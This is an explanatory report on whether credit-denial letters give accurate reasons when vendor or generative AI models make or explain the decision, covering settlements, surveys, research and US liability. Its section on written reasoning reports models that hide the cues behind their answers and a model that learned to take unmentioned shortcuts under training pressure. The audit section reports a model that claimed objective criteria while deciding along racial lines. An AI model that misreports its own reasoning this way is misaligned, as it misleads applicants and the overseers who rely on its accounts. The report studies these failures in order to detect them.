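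The failure of the automatic system is more worrying for a bank that uses a vendor's model. Sending difficult cases to a person is a safeguard only if that person can find out more than the software did. Earnest's employees couldn't, even though they worked for the company whose models made the decisions. An employee at Ruth's bank would have even less information.

Omissions from the menu could also hide the factors that most needed scrutiny. Earnest used schools' cohort default rates in its refinancing model until September 2017. The Attorney General's Office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. If an applicant lost points because of her school but her letter listed something else, she had no reason to ask whether the school should have counted, so such a notice does little to deter discrimination.

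Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. The settlement covered inaccurate notices, but also the cohort default rate, inconsistent decisions by underwriters, the lack of testing for unequal effects and a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, so the sum doesn't show what a lender would pay for inaccurate notices alone. The office didn't say how many notices were wrong.

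Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions. It must also have a way to confirm the accuracy of its systems for producing reasons and to validate "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". This is stricter than what the CFPB's examiners told the auto lenders to do, which was to validate the method, because a method that is right for 95 percent of applicants might pass.

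To do that, a lender must be able to reconstruct an old decision, and the settlement requires most of the necessary records:

| What Earnest must record | How it helps to check a reason |
|---|---|
| The inputs for each application | Someone can see what the model knew about the applicant |
| The model's prediction and how Earnest used it | They can tell whether the score decided the case |
| Each model's parameters and dates of use | They can rerun the version that scored her |
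| Each knockout rule's thresholds and dates of use | They can tell whether a rule refused her before the model scored her |

Earnest must keep documentation of its automated decisions for four years. Ruth's bank could keep her inputs, her score and its own cutoff, but only the vendor has the model's parameters. To meet the same standard, the bank would need the vendor to keep old versions of the model and either hand them over or rerun applications on them when asked.

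The settlement binds only Earnest and its successors, and it doesn't define "interpretable". A scorecard would surely qualify, but it's less clear whether a gradient-boosted model with restrictions on its inputs would. Earnest must first review its own compliance, with outside help if it chooses, and correct any faults. It must then report to the Attorney General's Office, and again annually for three years. Those reports could show whether a lender can validate reasons letter by letter at a reasonable cost, though the agreement doesn't require anyone to publish them.

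The case also shows that states don't need the CFPB's circulars to act against lenders that give inaccurate reasons. The CFPB had withdrawn the circulars two months before the settlement. Massachusetts based its allegations about the notices on ECOA and Regulation B and treated the violations as unfair and deceptive practices under its own consumer protection law.

### How well firms know the models they buy

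Surveys reach more lenders than the few that examiners and investigators see, but their questions are broader. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 118 firms. Fifty were British banks, and the rest included insurers, international banks and nonbank lenders. Third parties supplied a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17 percent in the 2022 survey.

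Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI technologies in their operations, and 34 percent said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the lack of understanding largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less well than their own.

The survey also found that 81 percent of the firms using AI used some method to explain their models, but a firm can have such a method and still be unable to explain an individual denial. The most common method was feature importance, at 72 percent, followed by SHAP at 64 percent. Feature importance, as the survey describes it, ranks a model's inputs in general. It might show that payment history matters most across all applicants. If a lender took its reasons for denial from that ranking, it would give every rejected applicant the same ones, including people who had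 never paid late.

More than half of the firms used three or more methods. They may have been careful, since a second method can expose a fault in the first. But methods often disagree, so a lender that uses several needs to decide in advance which one it will use to determine the reasons for a denial.

The regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties now supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In 2024 the figure was probably about a third, because third-party systems were as likely as AI systems in general to be rated highly important. If the two surveys counted in the same way, reliance on vendors for important systems grew quickly in two years.

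In the newer survey, only 24 percent of firms said they understood the third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the vendor's safety assurances, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report. The 24 percent isn't directly comparable with the 34 percent who claimed complete understanding in 2024, because the 2024 question also covered firms' own models.

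None of these figures is specifically about credit decisions or denial letters. About 100 firms completed the whole 2026 questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. The firms are also subject to British law, so an American lender might have stronger reasons to ask its vendor about reason codes. Still, accepting a vendor's word seems to be normal, at least among these British firms, so it is hard to call Ruth's bank an unusually careless buyer.

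The market for models may also be growing more concentrated. The top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of the providers firms named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. If lending follows this pattern, one badly designed set of reason codes could put errors in many lenders' denial letters at once. A good independent test of one vendor could also benefit all the lenders that use it.

### Credit unions and their vendors

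In the United States, the problem is probably worst at credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that credit unions use third-party AI models for core functions, including loan decisions. They typically lack the resources to build such systems themselves, according to people the GAO interviewed at a credit union, a trade association and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions.

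The NCUA can examine how a credit union manages its vendors, but unlike the banking agencies, it has no authority to examine the services that vendors perform. If Ruth's bank sends her the wrong reasons, its federal supervisor may be able to question the vendor as well as the bank. Were her lender a credit union using the same vendor, the NCUA could question only the credit union, which may have nothing to show except the codes it received.

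The GAO asked Congress in 2015 to consider giving the NCUA this authority, and repeated the request in 2025 because Congress had not acted. The NCUA's chairman warned that the authority carried risks, including that vendors might offer credit unions fewer and worse services. A vendor that sells mostly to small lenders might decide that federal examinations aren't worth the trouble. But without them, each credit union has to investigate the vendor on its own, with less expertise and bargaining power than a federal agency.

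The NCUA's guidance on managing models was also limited. It covered only models of interest rate risk, and the agency had last updated it in 2016. Examiners could consult the banking agencies' guidance but didn't have to follow it. The GAO recommended broader and more detailed guidance, and the NCUA generally agreed. The NCUA now has a web page of resources for credit unions evaluating AI vendors. These resources may help credit unions ask better questions, but they don't require vendors to answer.

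The GAO reported that the OCC had issued 17 formal notices since fiscal year 2020 requiring banks to correct problems related to AI. It also reported that the CFPB had taken six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020, including one over a bank's fraud detection system that unlawfully froze accounts. These totals cover every use of AI, so they don't show how often the regulators dealt with reasons for denial.

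The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023. Many managed their models' risks satisfactorily, and the review produced no formal demands for correction. But some banks had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent evaluation, and all seven provided only limited information on how they checked for bias. These banks are among those best able to afford specialists, so their record is weak evidence of how a small lender manages a model it buys.

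Representatives of financial institutions told the GAO that they were more cautious about using AI where explainability mattered or where they were unsure how the rules applied. Some industry representatives wanted clearer expectations on explainability and adverse action notices.

Companies that sell AI to lenders gave the GAO more positive accounts. One said its model cut the time and resources needed for credit decisions by up to 67 percent. One also said that credit unions using its model had reported a 40 percent increase in approvals for women and people of color. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the reasons given for denials, and a lender can approve more people while still giving false reasons to those it refuses. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and the GAO warned that its interviews can't be generalized to all companies that develop or use AI in finance.

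### Why wrong reasons are hard to notice

An applicant who receives the wrong reason for a denial usually doesn't know it's wrong, because it can be true of her without having caused the denial. Ruth has high balances, a new job and several recent inquiries, so any of these would look believable in her letter, however the model used them.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, of whom 800 have high card balances. The balances were a principal reason for refusing 500 of those 800, but a software fault makes the lender's denial letters cite high balances for everyone who has them. The other 300 therefore receive a false reason, but the letters seem accurate to them too, because their card statements confirm that their balances are high.

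Applicants can more easily catch a letter that misstates their credit history. If a letter cites late payments and Ruth has never paid late, she can get her credit report and look for an error. Even then, she can't tell whether the model used a wrong record or the vendor attached the wrong reason code to a correct record. If her report has no error, the bureau has nothing to fix, and she would have to raise the matter with the bank.

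Complaints are therefore a poor measure of accuracy, because they probably depend on how surprising a reason is rather than whether it is wrong. An applicant may well object to a letter that truthfully says her purchases at pawn shops counted against her, but she will probably accept a false reason that is familiar, such as "length of employment". A lender that judged its letters by the number of complaints would have an incentive to give more familiar and less specific reasons.

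Ruth could try to test a reason by fixing the problem and applying again, but the result wouldn't show much about whether the reason was correct. By then her other records would have changed, and perhaps the model too. If the bank refused her again, the original reason could still have been correct, since addressing one principal reason often isn't enough for approval. If it approved her, another change might have been the cause.

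Comparing letters with other applicants wouldn't tell her much more, because two people with similar letters may have very different records, and neither can see the other's score. A researcher would have trouble testing a lender with pairs of invented applications that differ in one factor, because the lender would look for a matching file at a credit bureau, and an invented person doesn't have one.

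The lender doesn't get much feedback on its explanations either. If its model approves too many bad borrowers, the losses eventually reveal the fault. But a wrong reason for a denial causes no loss in the lender's accounts, and because the applicant never gets the loan, there is no repayment record to compare with the explanation. Supervisors concerned with a bank's soundness also focus on bad approvals. The GAO describes only one AI-related letter to a credit union, and it concerned a program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

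Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's inaccurate notices prevented applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. That is a reasonable inference from the inaccuracy, but the settlement doesn't include evidence of what applicants thought their letters meant or what they did next. The study of feature responsiveness doesn't provide that evidence either, because it used models and credit data rather than applicants' accounts. Understanding a notice is also separate from its accuracy, since an applicant can understand a false reason and act on it.

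Officials learned about the faults at the auto lenders and Earnest through access to the companies themselves. Officials may choose companies they already suspect, so these cases can't show how common the faults are. But the absence of cases against other lenders isn't good evidence that their letters are correct, because a lender could have the same faults without any recipient of its letters being able to tell.

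## When a generative model makes or explains the decision

When Earnest's automatic system failed to produce a specific reason for a denial, an employee had to work one out without knowing how the scoring model had reached its result. A generative model could write a fluent explanation every time. How far the lender can rely on that explanation depends on what it uses the model for.

| What the generative model does | What a faithful reason must report | Where errors enter |
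|---|---|---|
| Reads the application and decides | The facts that moved the decision | The decision can vary between runs, and the model's account of it may be wrong |
| Extracts facts for another model to score | The factors scored, based on facts that are true of the applicant | The generative model can misread a document |
| Puts reasons into words after another method has computed them | The supplied reasons, with none reversed, dropped or added | The wording can change the meaning |

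Lenders probably have the least to gain from letting a generative model make the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that language models usually predict less well than established credit models on data in tables, but are increasingly good at extracting useful facts from text. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared a gradient-boosted model with three small language models on records from the lender LendingClub. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the gradient-boosted model ranked them correctly 73 percent of the time, and the language models 61 to 67 percent. The language models date from 2024 and were given no example loans, so newer ones may do better.

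### Stated reasons and measured effects

When a generative model makes the credit decision, the lender can prompt it for an explanation. Checking whether that explanation is true requires changing the inputs and seeing how the decision changes.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small open models could correctly describe how different features affected their estimates of whether applicants would repay a loan. The researchers used Shapley values from 250 applications to classify the effect of each of 12 numerical features as positive, negative or neutral. They also asked each model what effect it expected each feature to have. Depending on the model, the answers matched the measured effects for three to eight of the 12 features, while random guessing would match about four. Also asking for a short justification raised two models'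 scores, lowered another's and made no difference to the best one's.

In the LendingClub comparison, the model Gemma 2 answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios had a positive measured effect on its own estimates of repayment. A lender that used this answer as a reason for denial could tell an applicant that her debts had hurt her application when they had actually raised the model's estimate.

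These tests may be harsher than a lender's own use. The models received only the name of each feature, without an application, so their answers were general statements about credit, not reasons for a particular denial. The Shapley values were also estimated from four random orders of the features and five reference profiles, and other choices could have changed some of the measured effects.

Explanations of individual answers have done better in tests outside lending. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both found that reading a model's explanation generally helps people predict how the model would answer an altered version of the question. A refused applicant needs similar help, because she wants to know how a different application would have fared.

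But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, about 7 percent of explanations from leading models and 15 percent from two very small ones led every reader (all of them other models) to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. Swapping the men and women in the car's path reversed the choice, and no reader predicted this from the explanation. The questions weren't about credit, but 7 percent would be a high rate of misleading reasons in letters that the law requires to be accurate.

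One reason for such failures, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it reached it. Larger models still seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. One way of prompting made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons people gave, but less likely to change the decision. A lender that adjusts its prompt until the letters read well could therefore make them less accurate.

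### Audits of mortgage decisions

The gap between a model's stated criteria and its decisions matters most when the law forbids using the factor in question. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. The model's output described its evaluations as based on objective criteria, without regard to personal characteristics.

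The researchers then gave it 1,000 real mortgage applications, each in six versions that combined two races with three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Eight models from three companies showed similar patterns. In slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported an approval gap of 1.3 percentage points when only the applicant's name suggested race.

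The models returned only a decision and a rate, so the experiment doesn't show what reasons they would have given. But the two versions of each application differed only in race, so no list of financial factors could explain why one was approved and the other denied. Shanklin and colleagues argue for requiring faithful notices partly because a lender could otherwise disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

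Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60 percent. This is encouraging for lenders, but it also means one sentence in the prompt can change which facts affect the decision. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) likewise found larger racial gaps in interest rates with a short prompt than with a more detailed one. Anyone who wants to explain a decision later needs the exact prompt as well as the application, and should repeat any tests after editing the prompt.

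Tripathy and Buckmann tested newer open models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white people, and found no gap in approvals. But the two names still produced different patterns of activity inside the models, and artificially strengthening that difference could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction. They also made one model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its parameters, a tiny fraction of the total. A notice that omits race could therefore be accurate for the model they tested but become inaccurate after a small update.

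### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender could keep this text as a record of why it refused someone, but the text can omit what determined the answer.

Turpin and co-authors showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models often chose the cued answer and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the cue. Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

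Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

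None of these tests involved lending, and their rates don't carry over to it. A model may well mention an applicant's income more reliably than a planted hint. The bank also knows what was in the application, so it can test each fact without relying on the model's account.

The tests matter most for factors that a lender or vendor would prefer not to see. Suppose a vendor notices that its model's reasoning often mentions applicants' neighborhoods, and trains the model with a penalty for mentioning them. The mentions might stop while neighborhoods still affect decisions. Reasoning that never mentions a factor is therefore weak evidence that the factor didn't affect the decision. When the reasoning does mention a suspicious factor, the lender at least knows what to test.

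### Rerunning one application

Testing the decision directly takes only query access, but it is harder with a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers and can give different answers to the same application. A setting called temperature controls the randomness of its answers, but even at zero, small differences in how the computers process requests can change the result.

Suppose a hosted model denies Ruth's credit application, and her bank wants to know whether her eight months in the job affected the decision. The bank changes her time in the job to three years, leaves the rest of the application alone, and runs both the original and the edited version 200 times.

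| Version of the application | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, eight months in the job | 164 | 82% |
| Changed, three years in the job | 110 | 55% |

The estimated effect is 27 percentage points. Another 400 runs would give a slightly different figure, so the bank also calculates a 95 percent margin of error:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{200}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{200}}\approx 0.087$$

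The effect is therefore probably between 18 and 36 points, so Ruth's time in the job clearly mattered. With only 10 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about 39 points, and the bank couldn't tell whether her time in the job mattered.

Whether the job was a principal reason depends on the effects of her other facts. Suppose that lowering her card balances to 25 percent of her limits reduces the refusal rate to 20 percent, removing her late payment reduces it to 75 percent, and removing her recent inquiries reduces it to 79 percent. The balances and the job are then her two leading reasons. The late payment and the inquiries have effects of 7 and 3 points, each with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the bank can't tell which comes third. Reducing the margin of error on the difference between those two effects to 3 points would take about 1,500 runs of each version.

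A model that returns a probability needs fewer runs, because each answer contains more information than a yes or no. AlMarri and colleagues used about 440 calls per applicant to estimate Shapley values this way. A lender with an open model can do better still by reading how strongly the model favors approval over denial directly from its internal numbers, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. Not every hosted service reveals those numbers.

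*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of this kind, which alter the input and compare the outputs, aren't suitable for judging a model's explanation of itself. Even if that is right, the bank must report what counted in the decision, and the test measures this regardless of what the model writes. But as with conventional models, the result depends on the comparison chosen, here three years, and changing one fact at a time can miss joint effects.

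Nearly one in five runs of the original application would have approved Ruth, so her refusal was partly luck, which no reason code covers. The bank could instead run every application many times and refuse an applicant only if most runs do. Under that rule, three years in the job wouldn't have been enough, because 55 percent of the runs would still have refused her. Of the four changes, only lower balances would have got her approved.

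The bank may also be unable to repeat the test later. The company that hosts the model can retire the version that refused Ruth, or change it without changing its name. The bank could rerun a fixed set of old applications every week and watch for shifts in the refusal rate. This would reveal many changes, but the bank can keep access to the old version only by contract. The federal guidance on model risk doesn't help because it excludes generative models.

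Free text causes a different problem, because it has no fixed list of factors. If Ruth attaches a letter, the model might respond to her employer's name, a spelling mistake or a remark about a sick parent, and the bank can test only the facts it thinks of changing. Some changes also contradict the letter. For example, if the bank changes the application form to say she has worked for three years, but her letter describes her first months at work, the model might refuse her for the inconsistency. AlMarri and colleagues warn that even the order and phrasing of the facts can affect a model's answers.

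The bank could make testing manageable by giving the model only a fixed form. But the bank would then give up the main advantage of a generative model over a conventional one, which is the ability to read ordinary documents.

### Extracting facts for another model

A lender can keep that advantage by having the generative model read documents and a conventional model make the decision. For Ruth, the generative model might read her employer's letter and enter her time in the job, and the old scorecard would then calculate her score. The list of factors is then fixed, and the bank can use the points table to find the reasons for the score.

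The facts can still be wrong. Suppose Ruth has worked for her employer for six years but moved to a new branch eight months ago, and the model enters eight months. She gets 15 points for time in the job instead of 50. With the right figure, her total would be 135, above the cutoff of 130, so she is denied the loan because of the mistake.

Her notice would cite "length of employment", the factor the scorecard used. She might never discover the mistake, because the notice doesn't have to say how long the bank thinks she has worked at her job. Her credit report wouldn't reveal it either, because the error didn't come from the bureau. The bank could solve much of this by printing the extracted figure in the notice. It could also store each figure with the passage it came from, so an employee could check it quickly.

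Extraction is harder to check when the model makes a judgment. If it reads the letter and enters "employment stability: low", the scorecard is using a factor from another opaque model. Telling Ruth that her employment stability counted against her would not explain why it was rated low, and the bank would have to test that label repeatedly to find out. A bank that wants explainable decisions would do better to extract only facts a person could verify in the document. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that a language model's biases may pass into the credit decision in combined systems like this.

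### Writing the letter

Generative models are most reliable when they receive the reasons and only have to relay them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models a ranked list of the features behind a credit model's prediction and asked them to return the list. The 3,000 answers contained one error, in which a model changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months.

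The researchers then withheld the list and asked the models to name the four most important features. When the credit model was gradient-boosted, the answers shared an average of 10 to 23 percent of their features with the SHAP ranking. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give about 17 percent. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the overlap to between 20 and 38 percent.

A bank that can't inspect its vendor's model might give a chatbot an application and ask why the model rejected it. These results suggest that the chatbot's answer would be little more than a guess about what usually matters in lending.

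Explaining the reasons in sentences is harder than copying a list of them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for 100 applicants whom a credit model had refused. The applicants came from a set of German loan records from the 1970s. Each language model received the applicant's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the explanations stated each aspect of those features correctly.

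| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Across the credit data and three other datasets, 86 percent of the errors about direction presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most frequent kind of error a "plausible falsehood". In the German records, for example, having no checking account sounds like a weakness but counted in an applicant's favor, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly.

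*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines one explanation written by a language model. The applicant had asked for a loan as large as a full year's income, and the credit model predicted a 94 percent risk of default. The explanation left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. It instead listed the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture as causes of the high risk, although all three had lowered it. ECOA prohibits discrimination by age, so a lender that mailed this text would have falsely admitted to breaking the law. The language model was very small, and Pratama and Tseng stress that one case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

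Both studies gave the language model factors that helped the applicant as well as factors that hurt her. A denial letter needs only the factors that hurt her. If the lender gave the model only those, the most common error would be far less likely, though neither study tested this.

Pratama and Tseng recommend having a program check each text before anyone relies on it. The program would confirm that every factor in the text is on the supplied list, that each direction is right and that the largest factor appears. If a text fails, the lender uses a fixed template instead. For a denial letter, the last check should require every principal reason, because under the CFPB's comments a lender can't leave any out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that someone who hears only one of three reasons they are ineligible may fix it, apply again and get another denial.

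The checking program can also make mistakes, because it has to find the factors in ordinary prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model for this, and it made no errors on 94 of 100 sampled explanations.

Mistakes in the wording can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini tended to put the checking account first, regardless of the ranking it was given. That account was less often the top factor for women, so the model named the top factor correctly for 65 percent of women and 90 percent of men. The two most accurate models showed no such differences. A small model that a bank can run on its own computers keeps applicants' data private, but the small models in this study made the most mistakes.

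Done well, a generated explanation can make the notice clearer. One explanation in the study told an applicant that the 48-month loan requested was much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. A notice that says only "length of loan" doesn't tell the applicant that the loan was too long or how it compared with approved loans. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary readers found such explanations easier to understand than the SHAP values behind them, and preferred them. Denial letters don't contain SHAP values, however, so it is less certain how much a generated explanation would improve on a well-written template.

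Generated text may help most with reasons that have no standard phrase, such as a combination of high balances and a new job. Even for these reasons, a generative model could draft one clear sentence per reason code, with blanks for the applicant's figures, rather than new text for every applicant. A person who knows what the code means could then correct and approve the sentence. Applicants would get clearer wording, and the lender would have to check each sentence only once.

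## Who is liable in the United States when the reasons are wrong

If Ruth could show that her letter gave a false reason, she would still need to identify a company legally responsible for it. Her bank is the obvious one, because ECOA puts the duty to give reasons on the "creditor". The definition of "creditor" also determines whether she has an ECOA claim against the vendor whose software produced the reason.

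### Who counts as a creditor

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1691a(e), a creditor is anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or regularly arranges for someone else to do so. A company that takes over a loan from the original creditor is also a creditor if it participates in the decision to lend.

The CFPB's version of Regulation B covers most lenders, and the Federal Reserve's covers certain car dealers outside the CFPB's authority. Both define "creditor" the same way. The Federal Reserve's version, in the government's online eCFR, defines it as a person who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* extends this to "all persons participating in the credit decision". Its example is a potential buyer of the loan that influences the decision by indicating whether it would buy. A company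 can therefore be a creditor without lending any money or dealing with the applicant.

Under Regulation B, a company is also liable for another creditor's violation only if it "knew or had reasonable notice" of the offending practice before it became involved in the transaction. This could protect an investor that buys loans without knowing about the lender's faulty letters. It doesn't help Ruth's bank, which committed the violation itself when it refused her and sent the letter.

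### Applying the definition to vendors

It is uncertain whether Ruth's vendor is a creditor. A score that largely decides an application influences the result at least as much as a potential buyer's opinion of the loan does. But the buyer is deciding whether it wants the loan, while the vendor supplies information for the lender's decision. Credit bureaus also supply such information, and the FCRA treats them as not having made the decision.

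How the arrangement works probably matters more than what the contract calls the vendor. Ruth's bank chose the cutoff and can override the score, which makes the vendor look like a supplier. If the vendor had set the cutoff and the bank had accepted every recommendation without review, the vendor would look much more like a participant.

Two cases from other sectors offer analogies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court reasoned that the software, as he described it, took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and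 over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies the allegations, and neither ruling decided whether they were true.

That reasoning resembles Regulation B's participation test. But federal employment law expressly covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged discrimination, whereas Ruth is complaining about a false explanation.

In *Louis v. SafeRent*, rental applicants with housing vouchers sued a company that scored tenants for landlords. SafeRent argued that the landlords made the decisions. A federal court in Massachusetts let the main housing discrimination claims proceed in July 2023 and approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and accept limits on scoring applicants with vouchers, but admitted no fault. The case helps Ruth less than *Mobley* does because the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination isn't limited to landlords, whereas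 only creditors have a duty to explain a credit denial.

Regulation B already gives lenders some responsibility for models they buy. Under the CFPB's comments on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system built on several lenders' data must ensure that someone validates it on the lender's own data when they become available. This requirement applies to systems that qualify to use age as a factor. It concerns how well the score predicts repayment, so a lender could meet it and still send the wrong reasons.

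### Partner banks and car dealers

A financial technology company (fintech) that runs underwriting for a partner bank is easier to classify. In a typical arrangement, the fintech finds the customer, applies its own model and proposes the terms, while the bank approves the lending policy and makes the loan, so both regularly participate in credit decisions. The customer first owes the money to the bank, but a comment reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1002* states that the definition of a creditor isn't restricted to the party to whom the debt is initially payable.

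Ruth could therefore have a claim against both the bank and the fintech if the fintech's model produced a false reason. The bank might argue that the violation was the fintech's, but this argument is weak if the bank itself refused the loan. It is weaker still if the bank's audits had found errors in the fintech's letters, because the bank would then have had notice of the practice.

A car dealer that only accepts applications and passes them to lenders counts as a creditor under the rules against discriminating against applicants or discouraging them, but it doesn't owe the buyer a notice. A dealer that regularly helps set the interest rate participates in the credit decision and can owe one.

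In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a car dealer who chose not to send a woman's application to any lender had denied her credit and owed her a notice. The same reasoning could apply to a dealer whose software rejects buyers' applications before any lender sees them. The dealer would then need to get reasons from a vendor's tool, just as Ruth's bank does.

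If the dealer sends an application to four lenders and the buyer accepts an offer from one, Regulation B doesn't require notices from the others. If she accepts no offer, each lender that refused her must notify her, either directly or through a notice from the dealer that names the lenders. She could receive four different sets of reasons from four vendors' models, and each lender would be responsible for its own.

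### The inadvertent error defense

Regulation B gives lenders a defense that seems to fit faulty software. Under § 1002.16(c), a failure to comply with the notice rules is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error. Section 1002.2(s) defines this as a "mechanical, electronic, or clerical error" that the lender shows was unintentional and happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". The official comments include examples such as clerical mistakes, calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing errors, but exclude errors of legal judgment.

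Whether a wrong reason qualifies depends on how it came about. The table assumes that the lender had adequate procedures.

| What went wrong | Would the defense apply? |
|---|---|
| A printer fault drops the second reason from a batch of letters | Yes |
| A vendor's update shifts the code table, so each code prints its neighbor's phrase | Probably |
| The vendor's tool ignores whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant | Doubtful |
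| Staff decide that "excessive obligations" is close enough to high card balances | No |

The third case is the most difficult. The lender could call it a calculation error, since the tool produced the wrong list. But the tool worked as its designers intended, so a court might well regard the problem as a bad method rather than a malfunction, particularly if it affected every letter the lender sent.

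The definition doesn't require the error to be the lender's own, so a malfunction at the vendor could qualify. The lender must still prove that it had procedures to prevent such errors, and trusting the vendor is a weak procedure. Debt collection law has a similar defense. In *Reichert v. National Credit Systems* (2008), a federal appeals court denied that defense to a collector that had relied on its client's figures without adequate procedures of its own. This case is also only an analogy, but the two defenses are worded similarly.

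Regulation B does not list adequate procedures. A lender like Ruth's bank would probably want to show that it tested the reason codes before using them, retested them after each update and checked the phrases in its template. It could also recheck a random sample of letters. If a fault affects 2 percent of letters, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad letter. If it affects one letter in a thousand, the sample needs to be about 3,000 for the same chance. The check works only if the person doing it can determine the right reasons independently.

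A lender that discovers an error in a notice must also correct it as soon as possible. If Ruth's vendor finds a fault in its code table, the bank has to find out which applicants were affected and send them new letters. It can't do that if it hasn't kept the vendor's codes, or if the vendor fixes the fault without telling the bank.

ECOA provides a separate defense for lenders that follow an official interpretation in good faith. The CFPB issues these interpretations through its commentary on Regulation B. A lender that compared Ruth with applicants who barely passed could rely on this defense if she argued that it should have used a different comparison. But it would have to show that its vendor used that comparison, so this defense also depends on information the lender lacks.

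### What an applicant can recover

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1691e, an applicant can sue a creditor for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. If she wins, the creditor also pays her lawyers' reasonable fees. A court can order the creditor to change its practices. She generally has five years to sue.

Actual losses are hard to prove. Suppose the bureau overstated Ruth's card balances, which were really under 30 percent of her limits, and the letter wrongly gave her recent inquiries as the reason for the denial. With the correct balances, she would have scored 145 and got the loan. Instead, she borrowed $5,000 elsewhere at 22 percent when the bank would have charged 12 percent, so she pays about $500 more in interest in the first year. To recover that money, she would have to show that a true reason would have led her to find and correct the mistake. If her balances really were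 high, the false reason might have caused her no measurable loss.

An applicant may also have trouble suing in federal court if the false reason caused her no loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose misleading credit files were never sent to third parties couldn't seek damages in federal court, because they had suffered no concrete harm. A lender could make a similar argument about an applicant who read a false reason and did nothing in response.

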